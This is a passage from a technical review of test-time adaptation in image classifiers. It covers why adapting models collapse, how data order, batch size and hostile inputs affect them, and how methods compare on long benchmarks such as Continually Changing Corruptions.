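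The researchers compared how often a model predicted a class before and after adaptation. In two cases, the model classified tissue images from different hospitals as normal or tumour. The other two cases used ImageNet-C.

| Shift | Class | True share (%) | Predicted by frozen model (%) | Predicted after adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
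| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, level 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, level 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

In the second case, the adapted model no longer detected any tumours. In the fog case, the adapted model labelled almost everything a geyser, perhaps because fog looks like steam. These networks used group normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each input, so unreliable batch statistics cannot have caused these failures.

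Four chosen examples show only that a large initial imbalance can precede collapse. Nielen and colleagues provided better evidence by changing the entropy loss so that inputs from over-predicted classes counted for less. Across all pairs of hospitals, their ResNet-50 averaged 87.4% balanced accuracy when frozen, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the new weighting. Although Tent raised the average slightly, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial number of pairs. The new weighting eliminated those failures.

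The intervention shows that dominance by one class contributes to collapse. It does not prove that merged clusters always cause this dominance, because the same weighting would also counteract dominance with another cause. Imbalance also cannot explain every loss of accuracy, since the two-cloud model fails without any imbalance.

The length of the experiments also matters. One pass through an ImageNet-C corruption takes fewer than 800 updates at the batch size Nielen and colleagues used, while the *Entropy Enigma* experiments ran for 50,000 updates. A model that looks stable under a mild shift in the shorter test could drift later. The two explanations are compatible if merged classes cause fast failures and drifting clusters cause slow ones, but nobody has tested this by measuring both on the same long runs.

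### Larger logits and misaligned features

In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the answers. A model can make all its logits larger, or push the logits of every input towards the same class. To measure the second, they divide the size of the average logit vector by the size of the individual vectors. The ratio is close to 1 when all inputs produce nearly the same logits. On images with heavy snow, logit size and this ratio both rose under Tent while accuracy fell.

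*The Entropy Enigma*, by contrast, rules out logit growth as the cause of failure in most test-time adaptation because the final layer stays fixed. That reason is too weak, since larger features produce larger logits even with a fixed final layer. The conclusion may still be right, because multiplying all of an input's logits by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, so growth alone cannot reduce accuracy. The second shortcut can reduce accuracy because it changes which class has the largest logit. Growth then shrinks the gradient, which makes the damage harder to undo.

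Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, look instead at how a network's features relate to its classifier. Their title refers to something desirable. "Neural collapse" is the tendency, late in training, for the features of each class to bunch together and line up with the classifier's weights for that class. For an image with features h and a class with weights w, they measure misalignment as

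d = ‖ h/‖h‖ − w/‖w‖ ‖

This distance is zero when the features and a class's weights point in the same direction. On corrupted ImageNet images that the model got wrong, the features were far from the weights of the true class and closer to those of the predicted class. The gap widened as the corruption became more severe.

Part of this result follows from how a classifier works. Without bias terms, a logit is the product of the lengths of h and w and the cosine of the angle between them, so if all the weight vectors have similar lengths, the predicted class must be the one with the smallest d. The growing gap is more informative because it shows that errors under severe corruption are too large for a small adjustment to fix. But Chen and colleagues measured a trained model, so their results explain where bad pseudo-labels come from but not how adaptation makes them worse.

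### How a teacher spreads its errors

These analyses mostly concern models that minimise their own entropy. If a student is instead trained on a separate teacher's probabilities, the gradient with respect to the logit in the two-class case is p_s − p_t, the student's probability minus the teacher's. A good teacher can therefore pull a wrong logit back across zero, which the entropy gradient of a single input never does. But the teacher is usually a running average of earlier students, so it gradually takes on their mistakes. The loss is also still zero if teacher and student both give the same class all the probability for every input.

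*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses this feedback in a simple model. Each input is a number drawn from one of two bell curves, one for each class, with means μ₀ and μ₁. The classifier stores an estimate of each mean and assigns each input to the class whose estimated curve makes it more likely. It then moves each class's estimate a fraction α of the way towards the average of the inputs just assigned to that class, as a slowly averaged teacher would.

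The researchers deliberately relabelled some class 1 inputs as class 0. Let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1, p₀ the true share of class 0, and d the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1. They prove that the change in d at one step is at most

α p₀ (|μ₀ − μ₁| − d/(1 − ε))

When the bracket is negative, the estimate for class 0 moves towards class 1. In their simulation, the true means were 0 and 2, so d started at 2. If ε stayed at 0.1, the bracket would reach zero at d = 1.8, so the estimate would shift only slightly. The model collapses only if ε keeps rising, which can happen because a shifted estimate also shifts the boundary, causing more inputs to be mislabelled. After the collapse, class 0 covers all the data, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

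In the formula, α multiplies the bracket but does not appear inside it, so a slower teacher delays the movement without changing where it stops. The analysis does not explain where the errors come from, since the researchers introduced them by hand. Without these errors, the same classifier settled on the correct curves.

A real teacher-student method failed in the same slow way. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, which also keeps a balanced store of recent inputs, through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times. Its error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, exceeding the frozen model's 43.5% on the seventh. On ImageNet-C, its error fell until the third pass but ended at 99.6%, compared with 82.0% for the frozen model.

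The CIFAR-10-C model ended up sorting most inputs into two classes, labelling almost every animal a deer and the vehicles aeroplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model were more likely to merge. This agrees with the formula, because when the two true means are close together, a given movement of the estimate covers a larger share of the gap between them. Developers can measure these similarities before deployment to find out which classes are most at risk of merging, but not when they will merge.

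### Which explanations give a warning

An explanation of collapse is more useful to operators if it identifies something they can measure before accuracy falls. Several of these measurements require labels or training data, which a deployed system may not have.

| Explanation | Does it cover teacher-student methods? | Does it give early warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy gradient | Not directly, though a constant answer is still a perfect solution | It shows the risk, but not when failure will come |
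| Confidence based on noise, with growing weights | Untested; the small model has no teacher | No; weight growth becomes visible too late |
| Drifting clusters | Plausibly, but the measurements are from Tent | Distance rises as accuracy falls, and measuring it needs clean reference data |
| Merged classes | Yes in principle, since the first teacher is the source model | Yes, if the operator knows roughly how common each class should be |
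| Larger logits and a dominant class | A dominant class can occur; the measurements are from Tent | Possibly for dominance, but the evidence does not establish how early |
| Misaligned features | Yes, as an explanation of the teacher's initial errors | No; measuring it needs true labels |
| Accumulating pseudo-label errors | Yes; the analysis models a teacher | Partly; it shows which classes are at risk, but measuring ε needs labels |

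The most practical early check is to run the frozen model on unlabelled inputs from the intended conditions and count how often it gives each answer. If it predicts "geyser" for a quarter of foggy street scenes, letting it learn from those predictions is a bad idea. Nielen and colleagues give no general threshold, and their hospital examples leave a wide gap. Adaptation worked when the frozen model classified 62.8% of images as normal and failed when it classified 85.0% as normal.

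The count also applies only to the conditions in the sample. A camera that passes the check in rain may encounter fog a month later, so the operator would have to repeat the check while the camera is in use. A frozen copy of the model should make the predictions for each check, because an adapted model may have acquired an imbalance. Even then, the check would miss a failure like the one in the two-cloud model, where accuracy falls while the classes stay balanced.

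## Checking the data stream: order, class balance, batch size and hostile inputs

Counting a frozen model's answers ignores the order in which the inputs arrive, and that order can determine whether adaptation helps. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) ran Tent on the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images in two orders. Tent reached 81.2% accuracy when the images were shuffled, but 23.6% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. The frozen model scored 57.7% in both orders.

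Before switching adaptation on, an engineer can use a recording of the intended stream to measure most of the properties that cause such failures. Several of these measurements need no labels.

### How a batch from a single class distorts the statistics

Suppose that one signal inside a network is 3.2 and 2.8 for two cars, and 1.2 and 0.8 for two pedestrians. The stored mean is 2, and the later layers take a normalised value above zero as evidence of a car. Fog lowers the signal by 2.5 for every image. If the network recomputes the mean and standard deviation from each batch, it gets these values:

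| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Cars after normalising | Pedestrians after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, two pedestrians | 2.00 | 1.02 | 1.18, 0.78 | −0.78, −1.18 |
| The same four in fog | −0.50 | 1.02 | 1.18, 0.78 | −0.78, −1.18 |
| Four cars in clear weather | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | none |
| The first two batches combined | 0.75 | 1.61 | clear: 1.52, 1.27; fog: −0.03, −0.28 | clear: 0.28, 0.03; fog: −1.27, −1.52 |

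Recomputing the statistics corrects a real error in the second row, where the stored statistics would put both foggy cars below zero. In the third row, it creates an error by making half the cars look like pedestrians. Fog moved the mean by 2.5 and a queue of cars moved it by 1, but recomputing removes both changes in the same way. Dividing by the small standard deviation then stretches a difference of 0.4 between two cars to 2.

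Blending in the stored statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did, protects against this only while the batch is small. If they count as 16 images, a batch of four cars gives a blended mean of 2.2, and all four stay above zero. A batch of 64 such cars gives a blended mean of 2.8, which puts half of them at zero.

### Streams in which the same class keeps coming

Real streams often look like the third row. Cars fill a motorway camera's view for long stretches, and a wearable sensor may record hours of sleep but only a moment of falling. Researchers call such a stream temporally correlated.

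To simulate one from a shuffled dataset, they use a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Its parameter δ controls how uneven the proportions are. When δ is small, one or two classes take up most of each stretch of the stream. When it is large, every class gets a similar share. For K classes, the average probability that two images from the same stretch belong to the same class is

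s = (1 + δ)/(1 + Kδ)

With ten classes, s is 0.55 at δ = 0.1, the usual setting in these experiments, and 0.11 at δ = 10, which is close to the 0.10 of a shuffled stream. An engineer can also estimate δ from a measured s. If 40% of the pairs within a batch share a class in a ten-class stream, then δ = (1 − s)/(Ks − 1) = 0.2, so results at δ = 0.1 are a better guide to that stream than results on shuffled images. The conversion is rough and assumes that all classes are about equally common in the long run.

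Gong and colleagues compared the accuracy of several methods on CIFAR-10-C and on KITTI, a set of consecutive frames from real drives. Other researchers had added artificial rain to the KITTI frames.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled (%) | CIFAR-10-C, δ = 0.1 (%) | KITTI with rain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 57.7 | 57.7 | 87.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 78.4 | 26.6 | 64.6 |
| Tent | 81.2 | 23.6 | 60.4 |
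| CoTTA | 82.2 | 24.5 | 64.6 |
| LAME | 55.9 | 63.8 | 88.7 |
| NOTE | 79.9 | 78.9 | 89.1 |

Recomputing the statistics causes most of the damage, and Tent's gradient steps add only a few points to it. LAME, which suits such streams, shows the opposite pattern. The KITTI column deserves the most weight because its order comes from actual driving. Tent lost 27 points there in rain that the frozen model handled well. NOTE gained 1.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so we can conclude that it did no harm but not that it helped.

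NOTE uses a different normalisation layer, which starts from the stored statistics and treats each image separately. It shifts the mean only if the image's own mean differs from the stored one by more than chance would explain, and then only by the excess. With a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and 64 values per image, the default setting ignores differences of up to 0.5. An image with a mean of 2.3 therefore leaves the mean at 2, while one with a mean of 3.5 moves it to 3. The layer treats the variance in the same way. Because the layer needs no batch, the model can answer each input immediately.

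NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 past images, balanced as far as possible across predicted classes. When the memory is full, a new image from a less common class replaces a random image from the most common class. After every 64 inputs, NOTE updates the stored statistics from the memory and takes one entropy-minimization step on it. Gong and colleagues trained their source networks with the new layer already in place, so their results do not directly apply to a finished model trained without it.

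This memory becomes less balanced as the model's predictions become less accurate. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) compares NOTE with the paper's own method, RoTTA, on streams that are correlated and also move from one corruption to the next.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 56.5 | 53.6 |
| Recomputed statistics | 24.8 | 47.1 |
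| Tent | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| LAME | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| NOTE | 68.9 | 26.2 |
| RoTTA | 74.8 | 65.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, NOTE's accuracy fell from 54.3% on the first corruption to 1.8% on the last, and Tent's fell from 46.7% to 1.7%. Recomputing the statistics for each batch, which carries nothing forward, still gave 41.2% at the end. Correlation can therefore distort the statistics and worsen predictions on the current batch, and updates based on those predictions then accumulate.

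RoTTA also keeps a class-balanced memory, but it discards old and uncertain images first. It normalises with a slow running average of the memory's statistics, and a slowly averaged teacher supplies the pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 52.9% without the memory, to 24.6% with ordinary batch statistics, and to 21.8% when plain entropy minimisation replaced the teacher. Even the full method ended up less accurate than the frozen model when Hoang and colleagues repeated the corruptions 20 times, so doing well on correlated data is weak evidence that a method will work over a long deployment.

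The simplest way to check whether an unfamiliar method is sensitive to data order is to run it on a recording twice, once in the original order and once shuffled. If its predictions for the same images differ widely between the runs, the order matters. This test needs no labels. The engineer can then use a small labelled sample to check whether the original order makes the method less accurate than the frozen model.

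### Small batches, mixed conditions and changing class frequencies

Most early tests gave the model large, shuffled batches from one kind of corruption. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead tests three "wild" settings, in which images arrive one at a time, a batch mixes several corruptions, or the class frequencies keep changing. In the last setting, each class in turn is more common than the others. In the extreme version, all the images of one class arrive before any of the next.

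They also compared batch normalisation with two types that normalise each image separately. Group normalisation uses groups of the image's internal signals, and layer normalisation uses all the signals in a layer. The batch and group normalisation networks were versions of ResNet-50, and the layer normalisation network was a vision transformer. Each cell gives the frozen model's accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, followed by Tent's.

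| Setting | Batch normalisation (%) | Group normalisation (%) | Layer normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 18.0 → 0.1 | 30.6 → 21.5 | 29.9 → 47.7 |
| 15 corruptions mixed together | 18.0 → 2.3 | 30.6 → 13.4 | 29.9 → 16.5 |
| Images in class order | 18.0 → 2.1 | 30.6 → 22.0 | 29.9 → 47.3 |

With batch normalisation, Tent failed in all three settings. Its accuracy on single images was 0.1%, no better than guessing. A batch normalisation layer can still compute a mean from one image by averaging over positions, but subtracting that mean removes some of what distinguishes the image from others. Niu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than eight images per batch.

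Larger batches are more reliable and, in a correlated stream, likely to include more classes. Gong and colleagues found that most methods recovered some accuracy as batches grew, but predictions became slower. A camera that supplies ten frames a second takes 6.4 seconds to fill a batch of 64, which is too slow for braking. The operator would need a method that predicts from single images and uses the batch only for later updates.

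The last row of the car and pedestrian table shows why a mixed batch fails. The shared mean falls between the two conditions, so clear pedestrians end up slightly above zero and foggy cars slightly below. A server creates this problem when it fills its batches with images from many cameras. Grouping the images by camera and keeping separate statistics for each group should remove much of the problem, although one camera can still record several conditions.

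Mixed batches do less harm when the corruption is milder. At the middle level of severity, Tent raised accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% for the transformer and from 39.7% to 41.1% for the network with batch normalisation. But it cut accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1% for the network with group normalisation.

Layer normalisation gives better results on average, but it still fails on some types of corruption. With images in class order, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy in fog from 47.4% to 69.3% but lowered it in snow from 15.8% to 7.7%. The ResNet-50 with group normalisation went from 28.4% to 49.4% on pixelated images and from 33.6% to 1.8% in fog. An engineer who tested only on fog would reject the ResNet-50 and approve the transformer without seeing that its accuracy falls in snow. The two models also differ in more than their normalisation, so the transformer's whole advantage cannot be attributed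 to layer normalisation.

Class order causes a temporary imbalance, because every class eventually appears. A lasting imbalance needs a separate check. If a road camera moves from a city centre to a motorway, pedestrians may be rare for months, and no practical batch size will restore the old balance. A balanced memory must then either keep old pedestrian images or replace them with cars. Most updates also come from the common class, and these can move other inputs across the boundary, as in the four-input example.

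Some warning signs appear inside the model. On the network with group normalisation, Niu and colleagues saw the gradient suddenly grow and then shrink to almost nothing as the model collapsed. They responded with SAR, which filters inputs and changes the loss. A follow-up paper, *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tracked two properties of the features. The correlation between different features rose steeply once collapse had begun. The degree to which an average feature favours particular classes began to grow faster early in adaptation under severe corruption. The second property is more useful as a warning, but the study compared individual runs that collapsed with runs that did not, which is too little evidence to set an alarm threshold.

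### Inputs from classes the model does not know

A classifier that knows only cars and pedestrians will label a deer as one or the other, and an adapting model then learns from that label. In the four-input example, a deer would shift the shared bias as much as any other input with the same logit. It would also change the batch's mean and variance, and therefore the predictions for the cars in the same batch.

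*SoTTA* (2023) is a method for streams that contain such inputs. It learns only from images with confident predictions and samples them evenly across the predicted classes. This screens out a deer if the model's prediction has low confidence, but not if the model confidently labels the deer a pedestrian.

Ordinary benchmark scores cannot show whether unfamiliar objects harm an adapting model, because every image in a standard test set belongs to a known class. An engineer can test for this by adding unfamiliar objects to a labelled recording and measuring accuracy only on the familiar ones. The frozen model's answers on the familiar objects will stay the same, and any change in the adapting model's accuracy comes from the additions.

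### Hostile inputs

An attacker can cause these distortions deliberately. A hostile image can cause an error only on that image if the model is frozen, but if the model adapts, it can also change the answers other people receive.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, demonstrated this with a powerful attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch. The attacker can add a limited number of new images but cannot alter the others or the training data. The attacker tries either to give one chosen image a particular wrong label or to make as many predictions as possible wrong.

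On ImageNet-C, putting 10 hostile images in a batch of 200 made each of the six adaptation methods give the chosen image the attacker's label in at least 92.8% of trials. With five hostile images, the attack succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the method. It was harder on CIFAR-10-C, where it took 40 hostile images to succeed in more than 80% of trials. In the less selective attack, 20 hostile images cut Tent's accuracy on the untouched ImageNet-C images from 54.6% to 25.0%.

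The attack works mainly through the batch statistics, and the method that only recomputes these statistics was the most vulnerable, with a 99.5% attack success rate using 10 hostile images. This weakens the case for rules that carry nothing forward, because they limit an attack to one batch but don't protect a target in that batch. The damage can also be hard to notice. In one version of the attack on CIFAR-10-C, the attacker succeeded more than 75% of the time while accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points.

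*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with much less information. The attacker knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the training set, but can't see the model's parameters or predictions. The attacker uses a separate model to prepare images, then submits them like any other user, aiming to lower accuracy for everyone.

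All four methods tested were vulnerable to hostile inputs: Tent, robust pseudo-labelling, online test-time training, and DUA, which keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics. Ten hostile images lowered DUA's accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images from 76.20% to 41.83%. When about one batch in five was hostile, Tent's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images and 11.6 points on images with reduced contrast.

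DUA recovered from hostile images when ordinary ones followed. After 500 hostile images and then 500 ordinary blurred ones, it classified blurred images with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the frozen model. In the reverse order, its accuracy was 44.4%. A long run of ordinary images did not protect test-time training, which gained 8.5 points from 5,000 of them and then lost 22.6 points after 100 hostile ones.

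### How much the attacker's assumptions matter

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both papers made the attacker's job too easy. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the current parameters and other users' images, which an outsider to a cloud service rarely could. Cong and colleagues let the attacker submit all the hostile images before adaptation began, which Su, Li and colleagues say would not normally be possible. Their own attacker knows the original model, perhaps because it is public, but sees the answers only to its own images, which arrive mixed in with everyone else's.

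The earlier attacks were much weaker under these limits, so the researchers designed stronger ones. For each method, the table gives accuracy on ordinary images with no attack, then accuracy under the attack that reduced it most. The researchers spread the hostile images evenly through the CIFAR-10-C stream but concentrated them in a short period of the ImageNet-C stream.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
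|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 56.2 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 80.3 → 26.1 | 38.2 → 22.5 |
| EATA, which skips uncertain inputs | 82.0 → 54.8 | not reported |
| CoTTA | 83.5 → 81.7 | 37.5 → 27.6 |
| ROID, which also averages model weights | 83.6 → 80.9 | 49.6 → 40.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. That is fair for CoTTA and ROID on CIFAR-10-C, where both lost less than three points. On ImageNet-C, each lost more than nine but stayed well above the frozen model. Tent remained easy to attack, and on CIFAR-10-C it scored 30 points below the frozen model. The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as the assumptions about the attacker.

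Some newer attacks are designed to be harder to detect. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that makes the model misclassify only images with a particular trigger and otherwise behave almost normally. Monitoring overall accuracy or the number of predictions in each class would probably miss it. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning to federated systems, in which many devices contribute to a shared model without pooling their data. An engineer working on such a system also has to consider the inputs to other people's devices.

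### What the defences cost

Wu and colleagues gave the stored statistics more weight and used only stored statistics in the last few layers. This reduced their attack's success rate by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy and almost no extra computation, but an attacker who can add more images may still succeed. They also tried a source model that its developers had trained on hostile examples. It resisted small attacks well, but 32 hostile images in a batch of 200 succeeded more than 70% of the time.

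Cong and colleagues found that training on hostile examples prevented the damage to test-time training, but it reduced the model's normal accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. Three defences that needed less computation failed: using fewer colour levels, randomly resizing the images and compressing them.

The measures that protect CoTTA are more promising. Su and colleagues added several defences to plain entropy minimisation and tested them on CIFAR-10-C against two attacks, one using images that make the model uncertain and the other using images that it confidently misclassifies.

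| Defences | Accuracy under uncertain images (%) | Accuracy under confident errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 45.9 |
| Skip uncertain images | 64.1 | 53.8 |
| Also compare altered copies of each image | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Also use a slowly averaged teacher | 80.2 | 79.8 |

Skipping uncertain images takes little computation, but it left the model slightly worse than the frozen model when the attacker used confident errors. Comparing altered copies closed most of the gap, but the copies and the teacher need much of the extra computation and memory that CoTTA uses. Randomly restoring weights helped when it was the only defence but added nothing to the other three. These tests used one small dataset, and an attacker who knows about the defences may find a way around them.

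### Measurements to take before allowing adaptation

The predictions should again come from the frozen model, except in the test of sensitivity to order. The recording should cover every condition the operator expects, with inputs in their original order and in the batches the system will use.

| Property | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated classes | How often two inputs in a batch get the same answer, compared with shuffled batches | A much higher rate than in shuffled batches; with ten equally common classes, 55% corresponds to δ = 0.1 |
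| Sensitivity to order | The adapting model's predictions on the original and the shuffled recording | Many predictions differ, or accuracy on a labelled sample falls below the frozen model's |
| Batch size | Inputs that arrive within the permitted delay | Fewer than about eight, if the network uses batch normalisation |
| Mixed conditions | Cameras, sites and weather types in each batch, and the mean internal signals for each | Clearly different means within one batch |
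| Class frequencies | Answers per class for each hour and day, checked against a small labelled sample | One class dominates or disappears for long periods |
| Unknown classes | A random sample that people label by hand | Some kind of object keeps appearing for which the model has no correct answer, especially if its predictions are confident |
| Hostile access | Who can submit inputs, and the largest share of a batch that one party can fill | Untrusted users share batches or parameters with others; 5 images in 200 were often enough for a well-informed attacker |

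## Testing adaptation over millions of inputs

Some failures develop so slowly that an ordinary test ends before they appear. When Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions repeatedly, it fell behind the frozen model only on the seventh pass, so a five-pass test would have missed the failure. Length alone is not enough, though. Tent stayed above chance accuracy for 100 million CIFAR-10-C images, but on ImageNet-C it was worse than the frozen model after fewer than 1 million. A useful test also needs difficult images, conditions that keep changing, and a way to tell whether the model is deteriorating or the images have become harder.

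### Why 750,000 images were too few

Before 2023, the usual long test was concatenated ImageNet-C, the joined stream of 15 corruptions from the first section. Press and colleagues used a version with 750,000 images to test ETA, a method that minimises entropy but learns only from confident predictions that differ from the average of earlier ones. ETA averaged 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, and showed no sign of decline. But it averaged 1.1% on a stream ten times as long and of similar difficulty.

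CoTTA was losing accuracy but still ahead of the frozen model when the shorter stream ended, so nobody could tell whether it would level off. Some corruptions in the stream are also much harder than others, and the resulting swings in accuracy can hide a gradual loss. In addition, every change in the stream is abrupt, though many real changes are gradual.

### How Continually Changing Corruptions works

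Press and colleagues built a benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), to fix these weaknesses. Each run has 7.5 million images. Every image receives up to two corruptions, such as blur and snow, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. A run starts with one corruption. At each step, the program either weakens the first corruption or strengthens the second, until only the second remains. It then starts to mix in a third.

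To keep the difficulty constant, the researchers first measured how well a frozen ResNet-50 classified 5,000 photographs under 210 ordered pairs of corruptions, with 441 combinations of severity for each pair, or 463 million images in total. For each pair, the program then follows the path through these severity combinations whose average accuracy is closest to a target. If an adapting model loses accuracy along the path, the likely cause is damage to the model, because the images have not become harder.

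The runs differ in three respects:

- difficulty, with the frozen model scoring about 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard);
- speed, with 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step;
- the order of the corruptions, with three random sequences.

That makes nine runs per level and 27 in all.

CCC is still easier than many deployments. The program picks photographs at random, so the classes stay balanced and well mixed. All 7.5 million images come from the same 50,000 photographs, so each one appears about 150 times with different crops and corruptions. CCC is also shorter than many deployments, since a camera that supplies ten frames a second would produce 7.5 million images in less than nine days.

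### What happened in 2023 and in the 2026 rerun

These are the 2023 results for ResNet-50, as average accuracy over each whole stream.

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C (%) | CCC easy (%) | CCC medium (%) | CCC hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
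| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving important parameters away from their source values. EATA and RDumb, which restores the source parameters at regular intervals, were the only learning methods that beat the frozen model at all three levels. Recomputing the statistics, which involves no learning, also beat the frozen model at every level. Anyone who proposes a learning rule should therefore compare it with both recomputed statistics and the frozen model.

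Lim and colleagues reran the CCC benchmark in a single codebase and added newer methods, including PeTTA (from Hoang and colleagues), CMF (which extends ROID), and PALM (which varies the learning rate).

| Method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
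| RoTTA | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| PALM | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Newer methods are not reliably better. PALM, from 2025, was less accurate than the frozen model at every level. Adding COME, a change to the loss from the same year, cut ROID's accuracy to about 0.1% at every level. Lim and colleagues left recomputed statistics out of their comparison. In 2023, recomputed statistics scored 6.8% on the hard level, and ROID is the only method in the table above that exceeds that.

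Even ROID got about seven in eight answers wrong on the hard level. The researchers' own method, ASR, which restores some layers when the predictions become too concentrated, raised ROID's score to 22.2%. They call this a 44% improvement on the next best result, but a classifier that is wrong more than three times in four is no use for a safety function. Beating the frozen model means little on this level, because its score is so low that SAR beat it while getting 98% of its answers wrong.

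### When two studies disagree

The two studies report nearly the same scores for the frozen model, so their images must be much the same. Their scores differ for some of the adapting models, and in three cases the difference changes whether the model beats the frozen one. On the hard level, EATA fell from 8.7% in 2023 to 0.82% in the rerun, which put it below the frozen model instead of above. ETA rose from 1.1% to 19.0% on the medium level and went from worse than the frozen model to better. CoTTA rose only from 1.1% to 1.5% on the hard level, but that was enough to move it from just below the frozen model to just above it.

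EATA's penalty is one possible cause. EATA uses a sample of images to estimate which parameters are important. The official code uses clean ImageNet images for this, but Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream, reasoning that a deployed model should not have access to its training distribution. ETA and CoTTA have no such penalty, so something else must explain their results. Chance may be part of the explanation, since ETA's nine medium runs in the 2026 study ranged from 3.4% to 28.4%.

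Later papers don't settle the matter. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, also give 8.7% for EATA, but their accuracies for all the methods in the 2023 comparison match the original figures to the last digit, so they probably copied them. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, reports "CCC-medium" results from runs of one million images, less than a seventh of the full length. An assessor who sees a CCC score should ask who ran the method, with what code and settings, and for how many images.

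### Averages that hide failed runs

Lim and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. REM and C-MAE both hide parts of each image during adaptation.

| Method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard, average (%) | Hard, worst and best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 | 13.9, 15.4 |
| ETA | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 | 0.3, 2.0 |
| CMF | 61.5 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 0.1, 5.3 |
| ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 | 1.0, 25.8 |
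| REM | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 | 3.8, 38.5 |
| C-MAE | 51.2 | 43.5 | 26.9 | 22.7, 30.3 |

REM was the best method on the easy and medium levels, but it was worse than the frozen model in eight of the nine hard runs. The ninth run accounts for much of its 11.0% average. ROID's average was close to the frozen model's, though it was better in three runs and worse in six. The spread across runs matters more than the average because an operator gets only one run.

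Results for one network may not hold for another. Press and colleagues tested EATA on the hard level with nine networks. It did better than the frozen model on all six convolutional networks but worse on all three transformers.

### Conditions that return, and shifts at random times

Lim and colleagues also ran two tests of recurring shift, with 20 visits each. One repeated four ImageNet-C corruptions, and the other repeated four picture styles (clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches) in 109 classes.

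| Method | Corruptions, visits 1 and 20 (%) | Styles, visit 1 (%) | Styles, best visit (%) | Styles, visit 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3.1, 3.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| ETA | 30.6, 35.8 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| SAR | 24.4, 34.9 | 40.9 | 43.3 | 33.1 |
| RoTTA | 12.5, 13.0 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 34.3 |
| CoTTA | 18.8, 37.2 | 41.8 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| ROID | 35.3, 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 46.2 |

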